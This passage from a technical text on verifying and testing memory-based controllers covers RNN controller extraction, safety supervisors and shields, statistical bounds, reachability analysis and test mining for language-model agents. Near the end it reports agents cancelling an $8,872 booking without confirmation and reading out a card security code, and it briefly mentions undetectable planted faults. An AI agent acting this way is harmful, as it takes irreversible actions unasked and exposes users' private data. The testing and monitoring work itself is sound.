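*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives a small example in which the result depends on the controller's memory. A policy must reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but three of the environment's states look the same. A controller that has one memory node and always goes up succeeds with probability one third, while one with two nodes meets the requirement by alternating between up and down.

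Their method uses quantised bottleneck networks to extract such controllers, each with at most 3ᴮ nodes, and checks each one. If a controller fails, the method examines the controller's choices in the states that contribute to the failure. Nearly random choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do there, so the developer retrains it on examples that start in those states. If the choices are definite but wrong, the method adds memory units and extracts a new controller.

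The resulting controllers had between 2 and 16 nodes. On the largest navigation task, which had 160,000 environment states, a nine-node controller reached the target without hitting an obstacle with a probability of 0.98. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2 per cent of the optimum, but some reported costs are further away. On a maze with 23 states, the controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10 per cent higher than the 12.04 achieved by a near-optimal solver. On a grid with 25 states, it was 5.91, about 9 per cent higher than the solver's 5.42.

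Hudák and colleagues scale the approach to larger problems, where their controllers outperform those from leading POMDP solvers. Their method also handles a set of possible environments, such as several versions of a warehouse. After each extraction, a program finds the environment in which the controller does worst and adds it to the training set. The final guarantee is the controller's exact value in the worst of the listed environments.

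Model checking covers only the input sequences that the environment model can produce, weighted by their probability, whereas a complete test suite covers every input sequence. If no pedestrian in the environment model stands in front of the vehicle for more than 20 readings, a controller that behaves like F_30 passes the check perfectly. A deterministic controller with 16 nodes is also small enough to compare directly with a specification, and the tester should do this wherever the specification must hold regardless of probability.

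### A supervisor around an unrestricted policy

A supervisor checks the policy's actions before they reach the motors and leaves the policy itself unchanged. For the delivery vehicle, the supervisor runs the three-state specification on the detector's readings. If it is in state D and the reading is c, it passes the policy's action to the motors. Otherwise, it outputs S.

At each step, the supervisor receives one of four inputs, each combining a reading with the policy's proposed action. If the supervisor has three states, the W-method needs ten tests with 41 inputs in total, and passing them proves that the vehicle obeys the waiting rule on every sequence of readings, whatever the policy does and however many states it has. For example, if the policy behaves like F_30 and proposes G after thirty p readings, the supervisor overrides it.

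Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, describe a tool chain that builds and tests such controllers. Their example is a factory cell in which a person works beside a welding robot. It has three risk factors, including a person standing near the active welder. Each factor can be inactive, active or mitigated, so the supervisor has at most 3³ = 27 control states. The tool chain works as follows:

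1. A tool models the behaviour of the person, the robot, the equipment and the possible supervisors. A model checker then selects a supervisor that keeps the probability of accidents within the required limits.
2. A translator turns this supervisor into executable code, and separately into a symbolic finite state machine that serves as the specification for the tests.
3. The H-method generates a test suite from the specification, with one concrete input for each input equivalence class.
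4. Static analysis confirms that the code has the same number of control states as the specification and that its branching conditions match the guards.
5. A test program runs the suite against the code and compares the outputs.

If the static analysis and the tests both succeed, the code is equivalent to the specification on every input sequence. The H-method can miss faults outside the state bound, but the analysis has already ruled those out. The tests are still necessary because the translator that produces the code is hard to verify. The paper presents work in progress and assumes that somebody has already validated the model of the factory cell.

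Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar component a shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the available options before the policy chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) notes that a shield can give an absolute guarantee of safety only if it has a complete and faithful model of everything relevant to safety.

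In random environments, their shield uses a relative threshold, blocking an action if its probability of staying safe over the next h steps is less than λ times the best achievable probability. With λ = 0.9, the shield allows any action that is at least 89.1 per cent safe when the best action is 99 per cent safe, but it allows actions that are only 45 per cent safe when the best is 50 per cent safe. A claim that a shield protects a policy should therefore state λ, h and how safe the best available action is in the situations that matter.

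### What the supervisor leaves unproved

The supervisor receives the same readings as the policy. If the detector labels a person as c, the supervisor may let the vehicle drive, and its proof still holds because the proof concerns only the labels. The detector needs its own evidence, or the supervisor needs a separate sensor that is unlikely to fail in the same situations.

The proof also doesn't show that the policy does its job, since a policy that always proposes S satisfies the waiting rule but never delivers anything. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned policies often generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations and are vulnerable to inputs chosen to mislead them. Overriding an action can create an unfamiliar situation, because the vehicle stops where the policy would have driven on. The tester should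 record how often the supervisor intervenes and what the policy proposes in the steps after each intervention.

Stopping may also be the wrong response. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must make a tight turn into traffic next to a concrete barrier. To protect the steering system, one component limits the steering rate at low speed, so the car cannot follow its planned path and heads towards the barrier. The safety system brakes, which lowers the speed and tightens the steering limit further. The car can then get stuck, stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Each component is simple, and later analysis traced the fault to an unfortunate choice of parameters. A complete test of the safety system alone would not have found it.

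### What certification standards require

Safety standards help with complete testing by giving testers access to the code. Eder and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical software must make the source code available for analysis, so testers don't have to assume the number of states.

Eder and colleagues base their argument mainly on DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333, which covers formal methods and accepts model checking as a verification method. They regard a complete test suite combined with static analysis as a form of model checking, because passing it proves that the code is correct. They make this argument in a position paper, and a certification authority would still have to accept it.

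Passing a complete suite would not by itself satisfy the standards. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, requires developers to trace each requirement to the parts of the model that implement it. Eder and colleagues conclude that expert review of the model and equivalence between the model and the code are not enough, and they recommend a second suite derived from the individual requirements. DO-333 always requires some tests on the target hardware. For these, Eder and colleagues propose system tests that together exercise every transition of the model that occurs in normal operation. Unusual transitions, such as the train's jump away from its destination, can be left to the software tests.

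Eder and colleagues explicitly exclude neural networks from their approach, because conventional methods cannot specify and verify the networks' behaviour. Static analysis helps little with an ordinary network, but it can show, for example, that a restricted policy carries only ten readings from one step to the next, or that its memory consists of four values, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1. For supervisors and finite-state controllers, the original argument applies in full.

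These were the standards in force in 2021. Guidance specific to machine learning has appeared since, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and concept papers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A supplier who wants credit for a complete test of a learned component should agree in advance with the authority on what evidence it will accept.

### Checking the test tools

A faulty test program can report success for a faulty policy, so standards for safety-critical software also require checks on the tools. Gleirscher and Peleska consider four places where an error could hide:

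| Possible error | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| The specification used for testing is wrong | Compare the test suite with the behaviour of the original model |
| The theory behind the test method is wrong | Verify the completeness proof with a proof assistant, as researchers have done for methods of similar complexity |
| The program that generates the suite is wrong | Have an independent program check that the suite contains every required test |
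| The program that runs the tests is wrong | Change the supervisor's code automatically and confirm that the tests notice |

The last check runs the suite on altered copies of the code, as Hübner and colleagues did to compare test suites. Each copy must either fail the suite or behave the same as the original. If a copy passes but behaves differently, the test program is masking errors, perhaps because it skips a test or compares only the first output.

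This is harder with a neural policy, because a small change to one weight may leave every action the same, and nobody can easily tell whether an altered copy that passes is equivalent to the original. The tester can instead connect known faulty machines to the test program in place of the policy. For the vehicle's suite with k = 1, F_1, F_2 and F_3 must fail, while F_4 must pass. Any other result means that the program is not running the intended suite. The tester can check the reset in a similar way, by connecting a machine built to keep one bit of memory between tests.

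### What the tester may claim

If a windowed policy stores only the last w readings between steps, and the specification depends only on those readings, then passing all sequences of w readings proves conformance. For a quantised policy with a finite list of inputs, the tester can claim conformance once a program has calculated every reachable transition and found that they all agree with the specification. A table built from recorded play is not enough to support either claim. Both claims can be made without assuming a bound on the number of states, but the policy must be deterministic and the deployed version must be the one the tester checked.

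If the developer deploys an extracted controller, the model checker's result applies to that controller in the modelled environment, but not to the network it was extracted from.

If every motor command passes through a tested supervisor, the tester can claim that the supervisor's rule holds for every sequence of sensor labels. The tester should name the rule and the sensors in the claim, and should not describe the policy as verified.

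## Testing when no bound can be defended

Windows, quantised memory and supervisors help a developer who controls the design. A tester who receives a finished LSTM policy, with no proven contraction and no useful limit on its memory, cannot establish that it conforms on every input sequence. The tester can still bound how often the policy fails when its inputs come from a stated source, such as recorded deliveries or a simulator. This result needs no assumptions about states, guards or a finite list of inputs, and it also holds for policies that sample their actions. But a policy with rare faults can still pass, and the result applies only to inputs from that source.

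### How many episodes without a failure

An episode is one complete run from reset, such as one delivery. Let p be the probability that a random episode contains a failure. If N episodes are independent, the probability that they all pass is (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.001, this probability first drops below 5 per cent at N = 2,995. After about 3,000 episodes without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of episodes.

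Since (1 − ε)^N is at most e^(−εN), a simple formula gives nearly the same number for any failure rate ε and any accepted chance δ of being wrong:

N ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

The confidence level describes the test, not the policy. A policy that fails in at least 0.1 per cent of episodes would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to exclude | Episodes without a failure (95% confidence) | Time at ten minutes per episode |
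|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 21 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 208 days |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 57 years |

A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could have almost one failure a day and still stay within the 0.1 per cent limit. Simulation makes the lower rows of the table practical to test, but the claim then covers only simulated episodes. If one episode fails, the tester cannot leave it out. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent with one failure takes about 4,740 episodes, and the tester has to choose a plan that allows for that failure before starting.

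Episodes recorded on the same route may not be independent. Suppose a tester picks 30 routes at random and records 100 episodes on each, and the policy always fails on one route in a hundred because of a confusing sign. Its failure rate is 1 per cent, ten times the limit, but there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 30 routes will reveal the fault. For this fault, the 3,000 episodes count as only 30 independent samples.

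The result is also weaker if the developer retrains the policy after each failure and tests again until one version completes the test without failing. If ten successive versions each fail in 0.1 per cent of episodes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

### Approximate equivalence queries

Model learning has the same problem with repeated attempts, because every new guess needs its own check. Angluin's answer was to let random sequences stand in for the equivalence query and to make each check stricter than the one before. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives the sample size for the i-th query:

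N_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

To derive the formula, suppose the guess and the policy differ on at least a fraction ε of the sequences. The guess passes a check on N random sequences with probability at most e^(−εN). The formula makes this bound equal to δ/2^i. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, the chance that any such guess ever passes its check is at most δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 3,689 sequences and the tenth takes 9,928. Ten queries take about 68,000 in total. The same schedule works for retrained policies, so the third version a developer submits must complete 5,076 episodes without a failure.

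A model that passes the sampled tests is "probably approximately correct": with confidence 1 − δ, it disagrees with the policy on less than a fraction ε of the sequences from the sampled source. A rule that holds on the model can still fail on the policy, but only on sequences where the two disagree.

### What random sequences miss

The faulty vehicle F_20 moves off at the first clear reading after 20 or more consecutive p readings. At ten readings a second, this means someone has stood in front of it for at least two seconds. If each test reading is c or p with equal probability, the 21-reading pattern that exposes the fault takes 2²¹ readings to appear on average, because it cannot overlap with itself. That is about 2.1 million readings, or 58 hours of testing.

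If each episode has 100 such readings, F_20 fails in about 0.004 per cent of episodes and has an 89 per cent chance of passing all 2,995. The tester then correctly claims a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But on the street, the first person who stands still for two seconds triggers the fault, and anyone who knows about it can trigger it deliberately.

If no episode is more than C times as likely in a new environment as it was in the tests, the failure rate there is at most C times as high. With C = 10, a limit of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent. For a single pattern of 21 readings, C can be as large as 2²¹, which raises the same limit above 100 per cent and makes it useless.

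The source of the inputs therefore matters more than their number. If readings repeat with probability 0.95, as in the random tails for F_30, the pattern for F_20 appears about once every 106 readings, or every 11 seconds. However, no source helps against every fault. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no feasible number of black-box queries will reveal.

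Tests aimed at a suspected weakness, such as long constant runs, are a form of falsification, the search for an input that breaks the specification. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification. The tester should also run these tests but not count them in N, because they are not random draws from the stated source.

### Checking a rule while learning

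Mayr and Yovine's method for extracting models from recurrent networks uses random samples as equivalence queries. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* applies the same kind of guarantee to a single rule. The learner builds a machine for the sequences on which the network breaks the rule, rather than for all of the network's behavior. If this machine accepts no sequences, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. If it accepts some, the network certainly breaks the rule, and the method returns real violating sequences and an approximate description of the whole set.

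For the vehicle, the learner would run the policy alongside a monitor for the waiting rule and mark every sequence that ends in a forbidden G. After a few short sequences, its first hypothesis would be that no such sequence exists. If none of 3,689 random sequences ends in a forbidden G, learning stops. A result of no violations therefore rests on the same evidence as passing those random tests, and F_20 would probably produce that result under uniform readings. The method is more useful when violations are common enough to find, because its description of them helps a developer see what they have in common.

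*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* compares three methods on 30 networks and 138 specifications: learning guided by the rule being checked, plain sampling, and extracting a model and then checking it. The error rate and the chance of being wrong were both 0.0005. The guided method finds counterexamples quickly, but that speed does not strengthen the conclusion about a rule when it finds none.

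The number of samples needed also depends heavily on the question. Measuring an unknown failure rate to within ε in either direction takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. With ε and δ both set to 0.0005, that is 16.6 million sequences. Angluin's first query takes 16,588 at the same settings, because it only has to rule out a failure rate above ε when no disagreement has appeared.

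### Sampling the memories a policy can have

Random episodes seldom put the policy in a rare situation after an unusual history. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) start from the situation instead, such as a robot next to an obstacle. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of the hidden vectors the policy could have there would make it choose a forbidden action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard.

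During training, the program records which hidden vectors occur in which situations. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a vector is feasible, meaning some real history could produce it. The program then draws vectors at random from the whole hidden space, keeps those the classifier accepts, and gives the policy the current observation with each one. The estimate is the share of accepted vectors that lead to the forbidden action.

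The margin of error is the sum of three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error of the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample sizes needed to bound the last two. For example, if the tester wants a margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence and the classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time, 2 points remain for each of the other parts. This requires about 10,400 vectors to check the classifier and about 10,400 more to check the policy.

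Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per task, all with GRU layers. In the navigation tasks, one agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must both push when they stand in front of a box. The baseline encloses the network's behaviour between linear functions and used the same classifier in the runs shown here:

| Task | GRU units | Violations, all vectors sampled | Violations, RNN-ProVe (99% confidence) | Baseline |
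|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 1.43% after 3.6 minutes |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% after 17.5 minutes |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | No result in 45 minutes |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% ± 1.76 | Not applicable |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% ± 2.12 | Not applicable |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds per estimate, not counting training. Without the classifier, the estimates for navigation were far too high, because most vectors in the hidden space never occur. The policies had done well in training, but on the 8 × 8 grid their violations clustered near certain obstacles, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

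The last three rows are weaker evidence than they appear to be. On the 16 × 16 grid, the result is consistent with any rate from 0 to 3.4 per cent, and more sampling cannot remove the 1.64 points of the margin that come from the classifier's errors. In box pushing, the figure is the rate for the worse of the two agents, and the chance that at least one errs can be as high as the sum of both rates.

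The margin may also be too small, because the program accepted only about 13 per cent of the vectors it drew for the 16 × 16 grid. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1.64 per cent of all the vectors drawn, about 13 per cent of the accepted vectors would be mistakes, and the estimate could be off by that much. On the smallest grid, an exact test of feasibility was possible and gave 1.44 per cent, so the classifier worked well there.

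For a fault like F_20, the dependence on training is a greater concern. If nobody stood in front of the vehicle for two seconds during training, the records contain no hidden vector from such a history. The classifier may then reject the vectors that lead to the fault. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covered the feasible histories. The method is also limited to discrete situations, observations and actions, and it needs many samples when violations are rare. Estimating a rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.8 million accepted vectors, even with a perfect classifier.

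The percentages give equal weight to all accepted vectors, including those that hardly ever arise in use, so they are not failure rates per episode. A rate of 0.1 per cent in a situation that the policy enters every minute is more harmful than a rate of 13 per cent in one that it never enters.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A clean record of 3,000 episodes supports the same bound whether the episodes were all alike or each brought something new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) makes use of that difference by treating software testing as the discovery of species. A species here is a class of behaviour that the tester can recognise. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next test will belong to a species nobody has seen yet:

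U = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests, and f₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out. This works because a test removed at random from the record would be new compared with the rest only if its species appeared once, and the share of such tests is f₁/n.

Suppose the tester sorts 3,000 episodes of random readings by their longest run of p. Runs of 16 and 18 readings each occurred in one episode, and every other observed length occurred in several. The estimate is therefore 2/3,000, or about 0.07 per cent. The tester can take this as a warning that longer runs are still to come, which a count of passed episodes does not provide.

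*STADS* shows that if no test has failed, the Good-Turing estimate also gives an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered. The argument works if any undiscovered error belongs to an unseen species, so the species must be fine enough to separate failures from correct behaviour. If the tester sorted the episodes by the vehicle's last action, there would be two species, both seen many times, and the estimate would be zero even though F_20 had gone unnoticed. Clusters of hidden vectors, which seem a natural choice of species for a recurrent policy, can have the same problem because one cluster can contain both correct and faulty states.

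Even with well-chosen species, one sighting is weak evidence. If the policy handled a rare situation correctly the only time it arose, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate there is still 95 per cent. After 30 correct responses with no failures, the limit is 9.5 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing estimation to deployed machine-learning systems with a threshold for the support each state needs, instead of checking only whether the state has appeared.

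Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certification companies set thresholds for this residual risk. The estimate covers an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a search tool no more efficient than the tester's. It does not cover someone who has the policy's weights and searches them for long-term drift. It also does not cover a changed environment, because it assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

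### Reachability analysis over a fixed horizon

Reachability analysis uses the policy's weights to calculate a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. If this set contains no unsafe output, the policy is safe on all those inputs, even if there are infinitely many. The calculation needs no state count, but it usually covers only a fixed number of steps.

Marzari and Marchesini give an example with one ReLU unit that adds each input to its hidden value. If the first input lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 1 and 3, the hidden value lies between 0 and 2 after one step and between 1 and 5 after two. If the output equals the hidden value and must be positive after the second step, the lower bound of 1 proves the unit safe.

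When each of several units has its own interval, the intervals include combinations of values that never occur together. If two units always hold the same value between 0 and 2, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow any difference from −2 to 2. The program may then report a possible violation where none exists, and this overestimation tends to accumulate from step to step.

Researchers have therefore looked for more precise shapes. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) uses star sets, which consist of a centre, a set of directions and a condition on how far a point may lie along each direction. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses polyhedra and adjusts the approximation for each input. In one example, the program proves that a network still recognises the spoken word "stop" after small disturbances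 of the recording. A vehicle could have this robustness around every recording in a test set and still behave like F_20, because a long run of p is a different sequence rather than a slightly disturbed version of one of those recordings.

The most direct way to verify a recurrent network, unrolling, copies it once for every time step and analyses the copies as one large network without memory. It scales poorly to long sequences because each step makes the network larger. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, instead look for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that remains true from step to step. This reduces the task to problems without recurrence, and their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

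The drifting memory cell from the LSTM example shows how an invariant helps. If each p reading adds at most 0.02 to the score for G, then t readings add at most 0.02t. S starts 0.6 ahead, so it still has the higher score after 29 readings, and the program has proved this without unrolling the network. An invariant that did not depend on t would cover runs of every length, but it is difficult to find one that is both true and tight enough for a nonlinear network.

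*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calculates exact reachable sets for ReLU networks in a control loop. Their program describes each set by continuous parameters between −1 and 1, binary parameters equal to −1 or 1, and linear equations relating them. Each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative needs one binary parameter to record which it is. With N such units, the set can have up to 2^N pieces.

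Their main experiment has two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units imitates the carts, and another with eight imitates their controller. The number of ReLU units that could be either active or inactive rose from three at the second time step to nine at the fifth, where the analysis stopped. The steps were 0.1 seconds apart, so the analysis covered 0.4 seconds of motion. If each further step added three such units, an analysis up to step 21 would have 57, and up to 2⁵⁷ pieces, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A solver might not have to examine them all, but this growth explains why exact results cover such short periods.

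To go further, the program can approximate some units by enclosing each one's true behaviour in a triangle. If a unit's input ranges from α below zero to β above zero, the triangle has area −αβ/2. The program treats the units with the largest triangles exactly, up to a chosen number, and approximates the rest. The proof still holds if the enlarged set avoids the unsafe region. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive unless a more exact calculation settles it. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to all the starting points that lead there, which gives the tester concrete failing runs. Because a network stands in for the carts, any proof applies to that network and not to the real carts.

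### Failure probabilities from a model of the environment

With a model of the environment, a program can calculate failure probabilities instead of estimating them by sampling. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group similar situations and calculate the range of probabilities with which the policy chooses each action in a group. From these ranges, a model checker derives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. The bound holds for every starting point they consider, including rare ones that sampling would miss.

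In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) model only the part of the environment that the policy can reach, and their method works for networks of any size. On a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, the method produced a model with 40,960 states and took 22 minutes. The policy never collided with an obstacle when it always chose its most probable action, but when it sampled its actions, it eventually collided with probability one. Tests with sampling switched off therefore cannot establish that a policy is safe when it samples in use.

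Neither method handles policies with memory, since both require the policy to choose its action from the current state alone. For a recurrent policy, the model would also have to include the hidden state. With four three-valued memory units, Crazy Climber's 40,960 states could grow to about 3.3 million, and with an ordinary hidden vector the model would be far too large to build.

### What the tester may claim

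After 2,995 independent episodes without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of episodes from the stated source. The report should give the source, the length of an episode, what counted as a failure and how many earlier versions went through the same test. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, the limit rises to 0.125 per cent. The claim does not cover hostile inputs, and applying it to a new environment requires a defensible value for C.

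Testers should report a Good-Turing estimate with the definition of species it uses. The estimate is not a guaranteed limit, and a value of zero does not prove that nothing new can happen. For RNN-ProVe, testers should describe the result as a share of the hidden vectors that the classifier accepted in a named situation, and give the upper end of the margin as well as the estimate.

A successful reachability analysis proves its result for every input in the chosen set, including hostile ones. Anyone reporting the result has to specify that set, the number of steps and any network that replaced the environment. A proof up to the fifth time step neither confirms nor rules out F_20.

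## Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The program sends the model a text, called the context, containing the instructions, the user's messages and the results so far. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a database query or a command to cancel a booking. The program carries out the tool call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop is a policy with memory, like a recurrent network, so the same questions about its states arise.

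### What counts as the agent's state

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A context with room for a million tokens, each chosen from 100,000, can hold any of 100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 different texts. By comparison, the hidden vector of 128 numbers had about 10^1,233 possible values.

The context is only part of an agent's state. Many agents also save notes and files that they read in later sessions. Their tools have state too, such as the bookings in an airline's database or the contents of a website. If an agent exchanges messages with other agents, those agents' contexts and notes can also affect its behaviour.

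Only distinguishable states count towards a bound, but this helps less for an agent than for a small controller. Suppose a customer mentions a ten-digit order number and the agent can quote it later. The question "What was my order number?" separates any two of the 10¹⁰ possible histories, so the agent has at least ten billion distinguishable states. Bounding the distance from known scenarios does not help either. These states are all one message away from the start, but reaching all of them requires an input alphabet of ten billion messages.

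The tester can choose to record only the name of each tool the agent calls, which hides details such as an order number. This may greatly reduce the number of states, but it doesn't set an upper limit, because any phrase in the context might affect which tool the agent calls next.

An agent with no memory outside its context is a windowed policy with a window of a million tokens. In practice, many agents replace older text with a summary when the context fills up, so information from before the window can still affect what they do.

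### The test hypotheses for an agent

Starting a new session clears the context but does not undo anything else the agent has changed. If one test cancels a booking, the booking is still cancelled when the next test starts. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, assume that the tester can reset the agent to a fresh session. But some agents are supposed to remember earlier sessions. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, suggest testing that a conversation continues after a restart. For such an agent, a reliable reset means restoring the notes, files and databases from a saved copy before every test, and replacing live websites and other agents with copies the tester controls.

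Determinism is also difficult to achieve. Lin and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its highest-scoring token, but still repeated their experiments five times because the results varied. When they planted eight faults in the instructions of a banking agent, their tests caught 6.0 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. This variation may have come from the agent or from the language models that wrote the test messages and judged the results. To repeat an input sequence exactly, a tester has to send fixed messages.

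No finite list covers the messages a user can send. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and relies on proxies. Testers can get a short list by grouping messages by meaning, but that list is adequate only if the agent treats all messages in a group alike. Kohl and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so two differently worded requests to cancel the same booking may lead to different tool calls.

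The implementation can also change between two tests. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, and Lin and colleagues point out that a change to the prompts, tools or safeguards can silently break a workflow. Kohl and colleagues rerun their tests after each such change. The tester should therefore keep every component at exactly the same version while running a complete test suite. An agent that adds to its own notes during use also changes between tests, unless the tester treats the notes as state and restores them at each reset.

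### Finite machines fitted to recorded runs

Three papers from July and August 2026 fit small finite-state machines to the behaviour of agents. The machines have between 7 and about 100 states, but these numbers depend on how the researchers labelled and merged the recorded steps. None of the papers claims an upper bound on the number of states an agent has.

In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues used twelve public datasets of recorded agent runs, including runs by agents that repair software, browse websites and serve customers. Their program first replaces every message with a short label, such as the name of the tool called. It then arranges the label sequences in a tree and merges all nodes reached by the same label. Finally, it removes transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other continuation.

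The resulting machine always has one state per label plus a start state. The datasets had 6 to 42 labels, so the machines had 7 to 43 states. Other algorithms give very different numbers of states for the same runs. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, this method produced 25 states, while an older algorithm called RPNI had 59,510 when it reached its time limit.

For the delivery vehicle, with the labels c, p, G and S, the method returns a machine with five states. It returns the same machine for the correct vehicle and for F_30, which moves off too early after thirty p readings, given enough runs of each. This is because the two have exactly the same pairs of successive labels: both can output G or S after c, and both output S after p.

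The machines reproduced new runs from the same datasets almost perfectly, and they rejected at least 99.9 per cent of runs whose steps had been shuffled. A single machine built from four language models' runs on a customer-service benchmark fitted each model's runs completely. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of steps more than the choice of model does. If a machine fits all four models equally well, its states and transitions alone can't reveal faults that only one of them has.

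Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs the method needs. If a machine has r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to observe all of them with probability 1 − δ. For the 51 transitions of SWE-agent, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 runs. A transition that appears in only one run in 10,000 still has a 93 per cent chance of being absent from all 693. If it appears once, the last step of the method will usually remove it. This makes sense for a summary, but a safety tester should inspect the removed transitions first.

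The machines are useful for monitoring. Features based on the machines predicted whether a run would fail, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.94. Predicting failure during a run was harder. A monitor for SWE-agent reached an F1 score of 0.904 after about a third of the run, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84 per cent of the runs failed.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) distinguish states by what happens next. They recorded 20 runs of an agent that looks for security weaknesses on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with at most 20 turns per run. A language model grouped the agent's actions and the computers' responses into categories. The Alergia algorithm then built a Markov chain, merging steps in the same category if their recorded continuations were statistically similar.

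Two of these chains had 57 and 41 states, and simplified versions for human readers had seven each. Other models could use the information in the chains. A smaller language model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one action at a time.

Each chain is based on little data, however. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven for each of the 57 states. A branch that the agent takes in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 20 runs. The chain also describes the agent and the computer together, so the same agent would produce a different chain on another computer. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of such models to future work.

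### Using a mined model to guide tests

Lin and colleagues go further and use the mined model to generate tests. Their program, AgentEval, has access only to the conversation. It first holds 12 conversations of up to six turns with an agent, or 16 of up to ten turns with a more complex banking agent. A language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and the program builds a graph with an edge wherever one activity follows another. The graphs had 30 to 43 activities on average for three of the agents and 96 for the banking agent. Since the conversations contain at most 72 replies, or 160 for the banking agent, each graph is based on only about two replies per activity.

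For each activity, AgentEval generates tests that follow a recorded conversation up to that activity and then change one user action. For example, the user might ask to cancel a booking before providing its details. Lin and colleagues compare the first part of each test to the sequences that conformance testers use to reach a state. AgentEval has no counterpart to the separating sequences that tell states apart, so two situations with the same label may be different states.

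The graph helped to spread the tests. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered 39 to 46 distinct checks that a correct agent should make, such as asking for confirmation. It covered 2 to 7 fewer when the test writer received only a summary of the graph. The tests also found real faults. An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and a banking agent received the wrong details for a card and then read out the correct ones, including the security code.

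Lin and colleagues state that their graph "can guide test generation but cannot judge correctness itself". If the agent always cancels without asking, the graph contains a direct edge from the request to the cancellation and does not mark it as wrong. If the agent quoted a wrong price during exploration, AgentEval uses that price as the expected answer.

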